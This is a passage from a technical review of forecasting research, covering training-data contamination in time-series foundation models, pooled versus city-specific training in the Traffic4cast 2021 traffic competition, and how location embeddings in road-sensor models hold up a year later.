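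Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect of direct overlap between training and test data on four versions of Chronos. They confirmed that 299 periods of daily rainfall from American gauges were in the published training files. They compared Chronos's forecasts for these with its forecasts for nearby gauges that were not in the files, over the same years. Chronos was no better on the gauges it had trained on. After adjustment for differences in difficulty, the largest advantage consistent with the data was 5 to 6 percent of the model's training loss.

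To find out why the effect was so small, they continued training several models with copies of rainfall series added to the data. Exact copies made no detectable difference in Moirai, and in the other models they made one only after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model. Chronos would rarely have processed even one complete copy of a given test window in its original training.

These results are reassuring about exact copies, but much less so about the pandemic. The comparison gauges had recorded the same storms as gauges in the training files, so any indirect overlap helped both groups and the comparison could not measure it. When Yang and colleagues added near-copies or blends of a series instead, TimesFM became detectably better at forecasting the original after 20 to 40 exposures. A large collection could contain far more than 40 series that fell sharply in March 2020, though they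 would resemble each other less closely than the planted copies did.

Other experiments found larger effects. Yang and colleagues cite one in which Moirai did worse on most affected datasets after researchers retrained it without the overlapping data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues found that adding related series from the test period changed a small transformer's error by about 12 percent on average.

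### Tests on later data and precautions by developers

Testing on data recorded after the training collection ends rules out direct overlap. *t0* reports such a test for hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. The GIFT-Eval training collection, which many developers use, contains the 2014 data twice but has no real series later than 2021. The table gives the MAE in megawatts for one-day-ahead forecasts in November and December, made from about three weeks of history. Percentages show the reduction in MAE relative to a forecast that repeats the previous day.

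| Model | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (small) | 160 (52%) | 369 (40%) |
| Moirai-2 | 197 (40%) | 457 (26%) |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 188 (43%) | 477 (22%) |
| Previous day repeated | 331 | 615 |

The models kept a real but smaller advantage in 2024. Chronos-2 had some help in both years because it received the actual temperature for the day it was forecasting. Overlap may explain part of the decline in the models' advantage, but demand in 2024 was also harder to forecast, as the errors in the last row show. Yang and colleagues warn against such comparisons for this reason. In their rainfall data, the change between decades was about twice as large as the difference they wanted to measure.

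Another test used Texas electricity prices from January 2024 to May 2026, which also postdate TimesFM-3's documented training data. The mean absolute error was $13.78 per megawatt-hour for TimesFM-3 and $13.90 for Chronos-2, compared with $23.57 for a baseline that repeated the latest complete day. The models had 21 covariates, including weather and power-station outages, while the baseline had none. The period included several severe storms. The *t0* models missed extreme price spikes, and their 80 percent intervals contained only 74 to 75 percent of prices.

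The advantage can disappear against better baselines. Ebrahim and El-Kotory forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. ARIMA's mean scaled error was 0.540 and TimesFM-3's was 0.607, but the difference was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 extended some recent movements much too far, including the 2024 cuts in interest rates. Relying on a recent window can therefore cause errors when a change stops, as well as when it starts.

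Developers have responded mainly by removing known overlaps. For TiRex and Toto, two other foundation models, they left out a solar-power dataset because several altered copies were in circulation. Another benchmark, fev-bench, replaces a model's score on any task whose data the model's developers report using in training. This lowered the first *t0* model's overall score from 42.9 to 42.2. The rule depends on honest and complete reporting, and it does not cover indirect overlap.

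The TIME benchmark consists of 50 datasets from outside the public training collections. TimesFM-3's error there was 36 percent lower than seasonal naive, a slightly larger advantage than on GIFT-Eval. This is good evidence that direct copying of training data does not explain most of the model's accuracy. But the datasets cover 2020 to 2025, so they may show the same pandemic effects as series the models trained on.

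## Does tailored adaptation beat pooled training? The 2021 traffic competition

Traffic4cast, a 2021 competition, gave every entrant the same traffic records from ten cities and kept the outcomes of the test hours secret. This avoided the overlap between training and test data that complicates the evaluation of foundation models. Entries that relied mainly on pooled training took the first two places in both tasks, but their lead over networks trained on a single city was small, and few entrants tried a tailored method.

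### Ten cities as moving images

*Traffic4cast at NeurIPS 2021* (Eichenberger, Neun and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's design and main entries. The data came from HERE Technologies, a mapping company, and drew on more than a trillion GPS positions from a large fleet of vehicles. Each city is divided into a grid of 495 by 436 squares, each about 100 metres wide. Every five minutes, each square has eight values: the volume and average speed of traffic in each of four directions, all on a scale from 0 to 255. An hour of a city's traffic is therefore like a film with 12 frames, each a digital image with eight colour channels.

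Entrants received one hour of traffic and forecast the frames 5, 10, 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes later. They also had a road map, the time of day and the day of the week, but not the date. The training data covered about 180 days in the first half of each year:

| Cities | Training data | Test hours per city |
|---|---|---|
| Antwerp, Bangkok, Barcelona, Moscow | 2019 and 2020 | None |
| Berlin, Chicago, Istanbul, Melbourne | 2019 | 100 from 2020 |
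| New York, Vienna | None | 50 from 2019 and 50 from 2020 |

The second row is the temporal task, in which the pandemic abruptly changes traffic in familiar cities. The third row combines a spatial and a temporal shift. The organisers call both tasks "few-shot", but entrants had no training outcomes from New York or Vienna, so forecasts for those cities were zero-shot in the usual sense.

### One network for eight cities

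Yichao Lu of Layer 6 AI, a company in Toronto, came first in the temporal task and second in the unseen cities. Lu (2021), in *Learning to Transfer for Traffic Forecasting via Multi-task Learning*, used a U-Net, an image-to-image network that researchers first designed to outline structures in medical images. It makes a forecast in three steps:

1. It stacks the 12 input frames and the road map into one image with 105 channels.
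2. An encoder repeatedly halves the image's resolution, so that each remaining point summarises a wider area of the city.
3. A decoder restores the resolution and produces the six future frames. Direct connections from the encoder preserve fine detail.

At every step, the network computes a square's new values from those of its neighbours, using the same weights across the whole map. It has no location embeddings, so it can infer local conditions only from the road map and the past hour's data.

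Lu drew training samples at random from all eight cities with training data and used the same model weights for each city. Lu calls this multi-task learning, but it is also pooled training because the cities share every parameter.

Lu also tried adding separate layers for each city and found that they made the forecasts worse, though the paper gives no figures. Lu's explanation is that forecasting traffic is much the same task in every city. Chen and colleagues' electricity network did have separate final layers for each region, and the difference may come from the inputs. The past hour of traffic and a road map contain a lot of information about how a city works, while an electricity model's weather, calendar and mobility inputs contain less about why two regions respond differently to the same cold day.

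### Pooled training against eight adaptation methods

Lu then compared pooled training with eight adaptation methods, using a U-Net for all of them. The table gives the MSE for six of the methods, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Temporal task | Unseen cities |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the past hour | 53.406 | 63.140 |
| Single-city U-Net | 49.127 | 60.114 |
| Adjusted normalisation (AdaBN) | 49.257 | 60.253 |
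| Covariance alignment (Deep CORAL) | 49.230 | 60.361 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (DaNN) | 49.096 | 60.077 |
| Adversarial training (DANN) | 49.104 | 60.175 |
| Separate shared and private representations (DSN) | 49.072 | 60.012 |
| Meta-learning (MAML) | 49.054 | 60.249 |
| Pooled U-Net | 48.659 | 59.732 |

The other two methods, DDC and ADDA, did slightly worse than the single-city network in both tasks. Four of the eight methods improved on the single-city network in the temporal task, but only two did so in the unseen cities.

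Pooling had the lowest error, but its MSE was only 0.95 percent lower than the single-city network's in the temporal task and 0.64 percent lower in the unseen cities. Compared with the best tailored method, its MSE was 0.8 and 0.5 percent lower, respectively. These differences are about half as large in the original units because MSE squares each error. Training for the temporal task took 20.5 hours with pooling and 68.4 hours with MAML.

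The U-Net trained on a single city achieved about 90 percent of the pooled network's improvement over the past hour's average in both tasks. It did this in New York and Vienna after training only on Bangkok, which suggests that short-term traffic patterns are very similar across cities.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the training data. In the temporal task, the single-city network had only the target city's 2019 records, while the pooled network also had 2020 records from four other cities, so only the pooled network had trained on pandemic traffic. For the unseen cities, the single-city network had trained on one city and the pooled network on eight.

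Lu does not state which data the eight adaptation methods used. Most of them took slightly longer to train than the single-city networks, so like those networks, they may have needed a separate network for each target and had much less source data than the pooled network. A fairer test would have given every method data from the same eight cities.

The tasks were also a poor fit for some tailored methods. MAML depends on fine-tuning with local outcomes, but New York and Vienna had none for training. In the temporal task, the only local outcomes came from before the pandemic.

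### How much a 1 percent difference means

Small differences in this competition can still be real. *Traffic Forecasting on Traffic Movie Snippets* (Wiedemann and Raubal, 2021) cites an analysis that found the ranking in the 2019 competition statistically significant. Lu gives no spread across the three runs, so readers can't check whether the difference in the 2021 comparison is significant. For the final entry in the temporal task, Lu averaged the forecasts of nine pooled networks, which reduced the error from 48.659 to 48.422, about half the gain from pooling.

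The score also includes a lot of error that no method could remove. HERE's vehicles are only part of the traffic, and the data record a speed of zero when none of them passes. In a small validation sample, Wiedemann and Raubal found that more than 98 percent of the volume values were zero. The squared error for speed was about 35 where there was no traffic and about 10,000 where there was, which they describe as "hardly better than chance".

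Low forecasts are a sensible response to this scoring. If a vehicle passes at a speed of 150 in one of every five intervals and the others are recorded as 0, a forecast of 30 has the lowest expected squared error, even though it never matches the recorded value. Much of the total error therefore depends on whether one of HERE's vehicles happened to pass. If chance contributed 40 of the roughly 49 points in the temporal task, pooling would have cut the remaining error by about 5 percent. The true share is unknown, so the 0.95 percent figure may understate how much more the pooled network had learned.

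### Bangkok before and during the pandemic

Lu ran a second experiment to find out which training data mattered. The target was Bangkok in 2020, and the training data varied:

| Training data | MSE |
|---|---|
| Antwerp, Barcelona and Moscow, both years | 35.374 |
| Bangkok 2019 | 35.118 |
| Bangkok 2019, plus the three other cities in 2019 | 34.977 |
| Bangkok 2019, plus the three other cities in 2020 | 34.826 |
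| Bangkok 2019, plus Barcelona in both years | 34.609 |
| Bangkok 2019, plus the three other cities in both years | 34.315 |

Local data helped even though they came from before the pandemic. Adding Bangkok's 2019 records to those of the other three cities reduced the error by 3.0 percent, while adding the other cities' records to Bangkok's reduced it by 2.3 percent. Training only on Bangkok was slightly better than training only on the other cities, but both were clearly worse than training on all four.

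Including another city's data from both before and after the change also helped. Adding the other cities' 2019 records reduced the error by 0.4 percent and adding their 2020 records reduced it by 0.8 percent, but adding both years reduced it by 2.3 percent, almost twice the sum of the separate gains. Two years of data from Barcelona alone reduced the error more than a single year from all three cities, even though it was only about two thirds as much data.

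Lu concludes that training on both years teaches the network to adapt to a change in period. One possible reason is that when all the 2020 records come from other cities, the network can't easily distinguish the effects of the pandemic from differences between cities. Having records from the same city in both years separates these effects. The network doesn't need the date, because traffic in the past hour already shows whether the roads are unusually empty.

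The evidence for this explanation is thin. Barcelona was the only city that Lu added on its own, and its traffic may resemble Bangkok's more than Antwerp's or Moscow's does. The experiment also had no network trained on Bangkok's own 2020 data, although those data existed, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the transfer gap the other cities closed.

### A correction factor for emptier roads

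The third-placed entry in the temporal task was the most explicit attempt to adapt to the pandemic. Konyakhin, Lukashina and Shpilman (2021), in *Solving Traffic4Cast Competition with U-Net and Temporal Domain Adaptation*, trained separate networks for each target city on its 2019 data. They then tried to make the 2020 inputs look like 2019 traffic. For every square and channel, they calculated

λ = average value in 2019 / average value in 2020

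The 2020 average came from the test hours, whose inputs were available to all entrants. The researchers multiplied each input by λ, ran the network, and divided the forecast by λ. If a square's average volume had fallen from 60 to 40, for example, λ would be 1.5. A reading of 30 would become 45, and a forecast of 48 would become 32. They raised any λ below 1 to 1 because they assumed traffic had not increased in 2020.

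On its own, the correction made the forecasts worse, raising the MSE of an average of three kinds of network from 49.455 to 49.880. Averaging the corrected and uncorrected forecasts gave 49.379, which earned third place. This small gain may have come only from combining forecasts with different errors, as happened when the French forecasters included their Saturday model.

The correction treats speed like volume, which may be a problem. When fewer vehicles pass, more of the recorded speeds are zero and the average falls, even if the remaining vehicles drive as fast as before. The correction would then exaggerate their speed before the network made its forecast.

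Konyakhin and colleagues also tried encoders that other researchers had pretrained on ordinary photographs. These had lower errors than the plain U-Net on held-out 2019 data in every city where the comparison was possible. On the 2020 test data, the order reversed:

| Network | Melbourne, 2019 | All four cities, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain U-Net | 26.759 | 49.695 |
| With EfficientNet encoder | 26.013 | 50.571 |
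| With DenseNet encoder | 25.739 | 49.808 |

A model chosen for its accuracy before a break can thus be the wrong one afterwards. The plain U-Nets, with no correction for the pandemic, would have placed third on their own.

Small choices in building and training a network mattered more than the choice between pooling and tailoring. *A Graph-based U-Net Model for Predicting Traffic in unseen Cities* (Hermes, Hammer and colleagues, 2022) lists a score of 51.283 for the organisers' U-Net baseline, which had a separate network for each city. Konyakhin and colleagues' version scored 49.695 and Lu's 49.127. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is more than four times the improvement Lu got from pooling.

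### Road layouts in unseen cities

A network can forecast poorly in a city with no training data because it has learned the layout of the source cities too closely. Wiedemann and Raubal tried to prevent this by training on sections of 100 by 100 squares instead of whole cities. To forecast a new city, they divided it into overlapping sections and averaged up to 121 forecasts for each square. They came third in the unseen-city task.

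Their U-Net had an MSE of 64.2 on whole maps, worse than using the past hour's average as the forecast. The same kind of network scored 61.32 on sections. U-Net++, a version with more internal connections, scored 60.93 on whole maps and 59.93 on sections. To avoid overfitting, Lu instead used an encoder that halved the resolution only once, and stopped training after 8 percent of one pass through the data. A shallow encoder also limits how much of the city can influence each forecast.

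Hermes and colleagues replaced the image grid with a road graph, so that squares without roads no longer affect the forecast. They kept the four compass directions by using a separate set of connections for each. Their single model, trained on all eight cities, came seventh in the temporal task (MSE 50.521) and fourth in the unseen cities (MSE 60.222). It had 5.8 million parameters, while Lu's entries had 1,710 million across nine networks in the temporal task and 17 million across seven in the unseen cities.

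To test whether their model depended on familiar layouts, Hermes and colleagues turned the maps of the eight training cities upside down and back to front:

| Model | Original cities | Flipped cities | Rise in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain U-Net | 51.531 | 53.679 | 4.2% |
| Graph U-Net with directions | 51.493 | 52.279 | 1.5% |
| Graph U-Net without directions | 51.976 | 52.282 | 0.6% |

The plain U-Net had learned something about the original layouts that didn't transfer. But a flipped map of Berlin still has Berlin's rush hours and driving habits, so flipping is an easier test than moving to a new city. Sungbin Choi, who won the unseen-city task, trained on flipped maps, which may correct the same weakness without a new network design.

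In *A Road-Conditioned Traffic Movie Prediction Network with Spatiotemporal and Structure-Consistent Learning*, Asamoah, Kyem and Aboah (2026) report a much larger benefit from using road layouts. They trained their network on Traffic4cast data from Berlin, Antwerp and Moscow and tested it on Chicago and Bangkok without fine-tuning. The network calculates features such as road direction and likely intersections from the map and uses them to adjust its traffic representations. Its root mean squared error was 10.6 percent lower in Chicago and 10.5 percent lower in Bangkok than that of a retrained version of Lu's method.

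These figures need independent confirmation. The MAE and MSE at five minutes are 70 percent of the overall error, to within rounding, for every method in every city. The error at 60 minutes equals the overall error, although an average over all horizons should be lower than its largest value. The training times for two of the baselines are identical to those in Lu's 2021 paper, which describes a different experiment. If the improvement is real, it is evidence for a better pooled model, not for tailoring, because the network never trained on data from the target cities.

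### Fine-tuning and traffic jams

Two entries in the temporal task combined pooling and tailoring. Choi averaged seven forecasts for each city, four from pooled networks and three from networks specific to that city. This gave an MSE of 48.494, 0.15 percent above Lu's. Eichenberger and colleagues note that Choi had found training on other cities harmful in earlier competitions. Choi thought the larger number of cities explained the change, but did not test this.

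Another team, Santokhi and colleagues, pretrained on the four cities with data from both years and fine-tuned a separate model for each target. They came eighth, but this is weak evidence about fine-tuning because their four models had only a million parameters in total.

The organisers obtained a more direct comparison by inviting entrants to forecast traffic jams. They selected 100 cases from Berlin and 100 from Istanbul, all on Tuesdays in September and October 2019. In each case, traffic volume in one square and direction was above its 90th percentile and speed was below its 5th for at least ten minutes. Lu submitted the original pooled networks and a version fine-tuned on Berlin and Istanbul.

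The fine-tuned version had slightly lower error on the jams and slightly higher error across the whole map. Wiedemann and Raubal's fine-tuned version also ranked just ahead of their original on the jams. These results suggest that fine-tuning adds little once a pooled network has trained on months of data from the target city. They don't test adaptation to the pandemic, because all the cases they cover predate it.

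Even the best entries gave smoothed forecasts, in which jams cleared gradually. In one Berlin case, the jam lasted the whole hour, but the forecasts had it clearing far too soon. Eichenberger and colleagues attribute the smoothing to the use of MSE. If a jam is equally likely to clear, with a speed of 100, or persist, with a speed of 20, a forecast of 60 has an expected squared error of 1,600. A forecast of either 20 or 100, the two realistic outcomes, has an expected squared error of 3,200. A low MSE is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict when a jam will end, whether its training was pooled or tailored.

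### Uncertainty in a new city and a changed one

A forecast could instead give a range of likely speeds. Timans, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested such forecasts on the same data in *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities*. They trained U-Net++ networks on the 2019 records of seven cities and forecast speeds an hour ahead in 2020. Moscow was one of the seven, so its forecasts tested the networks on a changed period, while Antwerp's tested them on a new city.

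Their preferred method combines two estimates of uncertainty. One is the disagreement among five networks that started training from different random weights. The other is how much a forecast changes when the researchers flip or rotate the input map. They add the two to get σ, and the interval around a forecast ŷ is

ŷ − qσ to ŷ + qσ

They choose q so that 90 percent of the outcomes in a calibration sample fall inside the interval. The table covers only squares with traffic. The constant method uses the same σ for a square at all times.

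| Measure | Antwerp | Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between σ and the actual error | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Average interval width, combined method | 4.4 | 22.9 |
| Average interval width, constant method | 13.4 | 23.8 |

In both cities, σ predicted well where and when errors would be large. Using it made the intervals much narrower in Antwerp but barely changed them in Moscow. Moscow, the familiar city, was thus harder to handle than Antwerp, the new one, perhaps because Moscow's traffic is denser and more complex.

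Antwerp was not strictly unseen, however, because the researchers calibrated the prediction intervals on its outcomes from the first months of 2020. The 90 percent guarantee also assumes that later days resemble the calibration days, which is doubtful when a lockdown begins between them. The intervals can also be narrow because many squares are usually empty. If vehicles pass through a square in fewer than one in ten time periods, a range close to zero can contain 90 percent of the outcomes and still miss every vehicle.

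Timans and colleagues also looked for unusual traffic by comparing how much the five networks disagreed during the 2020 morning rush hour with how much they disagreed on the training data. On average, the method marked 8.0 percent of Moscow's squares as unusual, compared with 0.8 percent in Bangkok and 0.9 percent in Barcelona. An operator might use this signal to decide when a pooled model needs local adaptation, but its reliability is unclear because the data contain no labels for unusual traffic.

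### General benchmarks for changes of place and time

Machine-learning researchers have had the same dispute about image classification. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven datasets, each with several distinct sources. It found that plain pooled training matched the best specialised methods when implemented carefully. Earlier studies were hard to compare because they had used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings.

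Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without using the target's outcomes. This matters because the pretrained encoders that worked best for Konyakhin and colleagues on 2019 data were not the best in 2020. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a standard procedure of trying 20 random combinations of settings for each target and repeating each final test with three random starting points. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) trains on all sources except one and tests on the one left out.

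Pooling is a strong baseline, but some later methods have done better. The 2023 paper reports an improvement from making the distribution of errors similar across sources, and found this more effective than making the representations similar. DomainBed is only indirect evidence for forecasting, because a forecasting network can use the past hour of traffic to infer how traffic behaves in a new city, and a photograph contains no equivalent information.

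Some benchmarks test models on real geographic shifts. One task in *WILDS* is to estimate household wealth from satellite images of 19,669 villages and urban areas in 23 African countries. *PGrad* (2023) describes the usual split of 13 countries for training, five for choosing settings and five for testing. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), predictions from a network with plain pooled training had a correlation with measured wealth of 0.868 in familiar countries and 0.830 in ten new ones. The decline is modest, and may be partly because wealth is inherently harder to estimate in the new countries.

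*Wild-Time* (2022) covers changes over time with seven datasets from different fields, and includes a streaming test for models that keep learning as new data arrive. Two works from 2026, Berthelier and colleagues' tests and Yin and colleagues' highway benchmark, apply similar ideas to forecasting. Neither provides the missing comparison of pooled and tailored models trained on the same cities and forecasting the same abrupt break.

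### An experiment to settle the question

The Traffic4cast data would allow a much better test, because Antwerp, Bangkok, Barcelona and Moscow have outcomes from both years. Researchers could treat each city in turn as the target, forecast its traffic in the later months of 2020, and compare five ways of training the same U-Net:

- on the target's data alone
- on the other cities, with no target data
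- on all the cities together, including the target
- on all the cities together, followed by fine-tuning on the target
- on all the cities with an alignment or meta-learning method, followed by the same fine-tuning

Comparing the last two would show whether a specialised method improves on ordinary fine-tuning, and comparing either with the third would show whether tailoring is worthwhile at all. Every version that uses target data should have the same amount, from one day to several months. The researchers should run the test twice, first with local data from before the break and then with local data from after it. They would also need a reference network trained on ample 2020 data from the target to measure the transfer gap.

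All methods should get the same number of attempts to find good settings, without using outcomes from the test period. With DomainBed's 20 combinations and three final runs, the experiment would need 460 training runs for each amount of local data. If each run took 20.5 hours, as Lu's pooled network did, the total would be about 9,400 hours, or 13 months on one machine. The results should include the spread across runs and separate scores for jams and squares with traffic. Four cities are still a small sample, so a consistent result in all four would be more convincing than a better average.

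Differences in the amount of local data may well explain why earlier studies disagree. In Yao and colleagues' taxi experiments, a tailored method beat pooling with fine-tuning, and its lead was larger with one day of local data than with seven. Traffic4cast's target cities had either about 180 days of data, enough to train a good local network, or none, which left tailored methods with no outcomes to learn from. The competition is therefore weak evidence against tailoring for a city that has just installed its sensors and has only a little data.

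## Do models that learn each location's habits hold up a year later?

Lu's pooled networks in the 2021 competition had no location embeddings, so they could not memorise the habits of a particular street. Many road-sensor forecasters do memorise such habits, which makes them more accurate on the usual benchmarks, which test models on the weeks right after their training data. A year later, the results are mixed. Stored habits made forecasts far worse on some Californian highways but stayed useful for taxi trips in Chicago, and the most accurate model in a recent Seoul test relies on them.

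### How a model stores a location

STID (short for "Spatial-Temporal Identity") is one of the simplest models with location embeddings. Its forecast for sensor i is

ŷ_i = f(x_i, h, w, e_i)

Here x_i is the sensor's last 12 readings, h and w are vectors for the time of day and the day of the week, and e_i is the location embedding. All sensors share the function f, a plain feedforward network, but each has its own e_i. The embedding starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it along with f. Suppose it is 7 a.m. and two sensors have identical readings for the past hour, totaling 200 vehicles each. If one is near an office park and the other near a stadium, traffic will probably rise only at the first. The network can forecast different values for the two sensors because their embeddings differ.

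Other models use embeddings to learn a sensor graph, which sets how much each sensor's forecast draws on the others. A common formula is

A = softmax(ReLU(E Eᵀ))

Each row of E is one sensor's embedding. ReLU replaces negative products with zero, and softmax turns each row of the result into positive weights that add up to 1. If three sensors have the embeddings (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the first sensor's products are 1, 2 and 0, and its weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so it takes about two thirds of its information from the second sensor.

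These weights stay the same after training. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that closes in one district and reopens in another. Traffic near the first sensor may then follow the third sensor instead of the second, but the model will keep using 0.67 and 0.09 until someone retrains it.

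### Six datasets, one year apart

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, ST-OOD, to measure the effect of such changes. They trained 13 models on one year's data, then tested them on the same calendar dates in that year and the next. They also trained a version of STID without its location embeddings. The table gives the MAE in the same year and in the next. STONE, in the last column, is a method designed to cope with change.

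| Data | Years | STID | STID without embeddings | STONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow, California | 2016, 2017 | 14.27 → 36.76 | 16.07 → 16.23 | 17.84 → 17.85 |
| Road speeds, New York | 2019, 2020 | 4.65 → 6.19 | 5.26 → 4.47 | 5.21 → 5.65 |
| Pedestrians, Zurich | 2019, 2020 | 27.85 → 38.54 | 33.36 → 36.39 | 30.76 → 49.22 |
| Bike trips, Chicago | 2019, 2020 | 1.30 → 1.91 | 1.37 → 1.92 | 1.34 → 3.06 |
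| Non-emergency requests to the city, New York | 2019, 2020 | 2.09 → 2.61 | 2.19 → 2.69 | 2.15 → 2.20 |
| Taxi trips, Chicago | 2013, 2014 | 13.73 → 19.74 | 16.47 → 22.22 | 17.37 → 17.62 |

In the same year, embeddings reduced the error on all six datasets, by 5 to 17 percent. In the next year, they increased the error on three datasets, reduced it on two, and made almost no difference for bike trips.

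The Californian result is the most striking. The network without embeddings was about as accurate in 2017 as in 2016, so the traffic had not become harder to forecast, and nearly all of STID's increase in error must be a transfer gap.

On New York speeds, the error of the network without embeddings fell by 15 percent. The test dates were in the second half of May, and in 2020 the city was under pandemic restrictions, which probably made speeds steadier. STID's error should have fallen too. If STID had kept its 12 percent lead over the other network, its error would have been about 3.95, so its outdated embeddings added roughly 2.2 points to its error, more than the 1.5-point rise shown in the table.

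STID was still more accurate than the network without embeddings, by 11 percent for taxi trips and 3 percent for requests to the city. The districts with the most taxi trips or requests are probably much the same from one year to the next. For requests, the three least accurate of the 13 models included the network without embeddings and an LSTM, both of which treat every district alike.

Four of the six comparisons end in 2020, so they reflect both a year of ordinary change and the pandemic. Only the comparisons on Californian highways and Chicago taxis test ordinary change alone, and their results are opposite.

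### Weakening the embeddings or refreshing them

Dropout can make the network depend less on its embeddings. It sets a random share of their values to zero at each training step, so the network must learn to forecast without them some of the time. Wang and colleagues tried shares from 0 to 50 percent. On the Californian data, moderate dropout reduced STID's root mean squared error in the next year from 54 to 24, but raised its same-year error by about 3 points. Removing the embeddings altogether reduced the next-year error only to 27.8.

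On New York speeds, dropout reduced the next-year error by only about 1 point, from 9.4, while the network without embeddings had an error of 7.7. The best share to drop also differed between datasets, and the researchers could see which shares worked because they had the next year's outcomes. A modeller who has to choose in advance might do worse.

In *Unveiling the Inflexibility of Adaptive Embedding in Traffic Forecasting* (2024), the same team, Wang, Chen and colleagues, tested ways to replace outdated embeddings. They used four networks of Californian highway sensors, one of which, PEMS08, is also in ST-OOD. The table gives the MAE a year later for two of their tests. STAEformer is a transformer with location embeddings.

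| Embeddings in the later year | STID, PEMS07 | STAEformer, PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38.96 | 33.45 |
| Set to zero | 32.23 | 24.09 |
| Recalculated from new data | 24.29 | 14.70 |
| Fine-tuned on new data | 23.66 | 14.42 |

In ST-OOD, STAEformer's same-year error on PEMS08 was 13.52. Relative to that baseline, fine-tuning only the embeddings removed about 95 percent of the increase in error, which suggests that the rest of the network still worked. Setting the embeddings to zero worked less well, probably because the network had been trained to use them.

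Fine-tuning took very little data, but the study is unclear about how much. It describes the sample both as 5 percent of the second year's data (about three days for PEMS08) and as 5 percent of the validation set (which would be about 15 hours).

The recalculated embeddings come from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise many numbers with a few. Each sensor produces 288 five-minute readings a day. PCA finds a handful of typical daily shapes in the training data and measures how much of each shape a sensor's traffic contains. The embedding is these amounts averaged over several days, and a modeller can recalculate it from recent readings without any training.

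A PCA embedding is therefore more like the slope and soil descriptors in the river models than like a learned identity. It also works for sensors that were not in the training data. With PCA embeddings, a STAEformer trained on PEMS07 had an MAE of 18.44 on PEMS08, compared with 33.45 for the local model with year-old embeddings, although the two tests may cover different years.

The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because the study's tables are inconsistent. They list STAEformer's error on PEMS08 before adaptation as both 33.45 and 30.50. For Graph WaveNet, which learns its sensor graph, they list the error on PEMS04 before adaptation as both 48.08 and 28.63. Recalculating the embeddings reduced the error in each version of the results.

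### Searching for relations that last

Other researchers have tried to make a model learn only relations that will still hold in later years:

- CaST separates the part of the data that depends on the period from the part that should last, and models how effects spread along the links between locations.
- CauSTG divides the training data into different periods and looks for model weights that remain stable across them.
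- STONE changes the sensor graph during training and looks for representations that still support good forecasts. *A General ReLearner* (2026) describes the changes as masking operations.

Wang and colleagues conclude that STID outperformed these methods on most tasks, and that STONE holds up only because it fits the training data poorly. But in their table, STONE's next-year MAE was 9 to 51 percent lower than STID's on four of the six datasets. On the other two, it was 60 percent higher for Chicago bikes and 28 percent higher for Zurich pedestrians.

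The network without embeddings is a harder baseline for STONE to beat, and STONE did so on only two datasets, taxi trips and requests to the city. On the Californian data, the two models were equally stable from one year to the next, but the simpler network was more accurate each year.

However, the figures for these three methods need an explanation before anyone relies on them. CaST's MAE is 33 percent higher than STONE's on all six datasets in the same year, and 26 percent higher on all six in the next year. CauSTG's is 10 percent higher than CaST's on all six datasets in both years. Separately trained models would not differ by the same proportion on taxi trips as on pedestrian counts.

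A third study by the team, *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has a similar problem. It compares the three methods on New York speeds from 2019 to 2022. In all four years, CaST's MAE is exactly 0.05 higher than STONE's, and CauSTG's is exactly 0.10 higher. STONE's error for 2020 is 6.80 in this study but 5.65 in ST-OOD. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence for or against searching for lasting relations.

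ST-OOD also contradicts itself on simpler points. Its summary table dates the Californian tests to 2017 and 2018, but the text describes data from 2016 and 2017. The table dates the Chicago bike trips to 2019 and 2020 and counts 609 stations, whereas the text gives 2013 and 2014 and 585 stations. If the text is right, the pandemic could not have affected the bike results. The text also says that the smallest average rise in root mean squared error was 40 percent, for New York speeds, but the results table gives 40 percent for requests to the city and 21 percent for speeds.

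The researchers' main objection to these methods is that nobody can define in advance which relations in a city will last, because the next hospital or shopping centre could open anywhere. This objection doesn't depend on the disputed figures. They think exposing a model to varied conditions is more promising. Their method learns several sensor graphs for different parts of the day and mixes them according to the current readings.

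This method cut Graph WaveNet's next-year error from 34.86 to 17.14 on PEMS08 and from 33.16 to 26.01 on PEMS04, though an LSTM with no sensor graph had a lower error on PEMS04 (24.26). One of the reported results for STAEformer must be wrong, because its root mean squared error (23.29) is lower than its mean absolute error (24.16), which is mathematically impossible.

### Could changed sensors explain the Californian jump?

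An error that more than doubles in an ordinary year is surprising, because new buildings and roads rarely change traffic at most of a region's sensors within 12 months. A change in the sensors or their labels could also explain the increase. If the later data listed the sensors in a different order, STID would apply each embedding to the wrong place. A network without embeddings would be unaffected because it treats every sensor alike. This would produce the pattern in the table, where STID's error rises from 14.27 to 36.76 and the other network's barely changes.

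Wang and colleagues state that the sensors are the same in both years, which may well be true, but they do not describe how they matched sensors across the years. Even a correctly matched sensor can behave differently if engineers have recalibrated it or moved it to another lane.

Some of the results are consistent with mislabelled sensors. STGCN, which uses a fixed map of the links between sensors, had the largest rise in error in ST-OOD, from 15.76 to 69.17. Mislabelled sensors would make the whole map wrong. Outdated links are an unlikely cause, because real road links change little in a year. This is only a hint, because common versions of STGCN also learn some values for each sensor.

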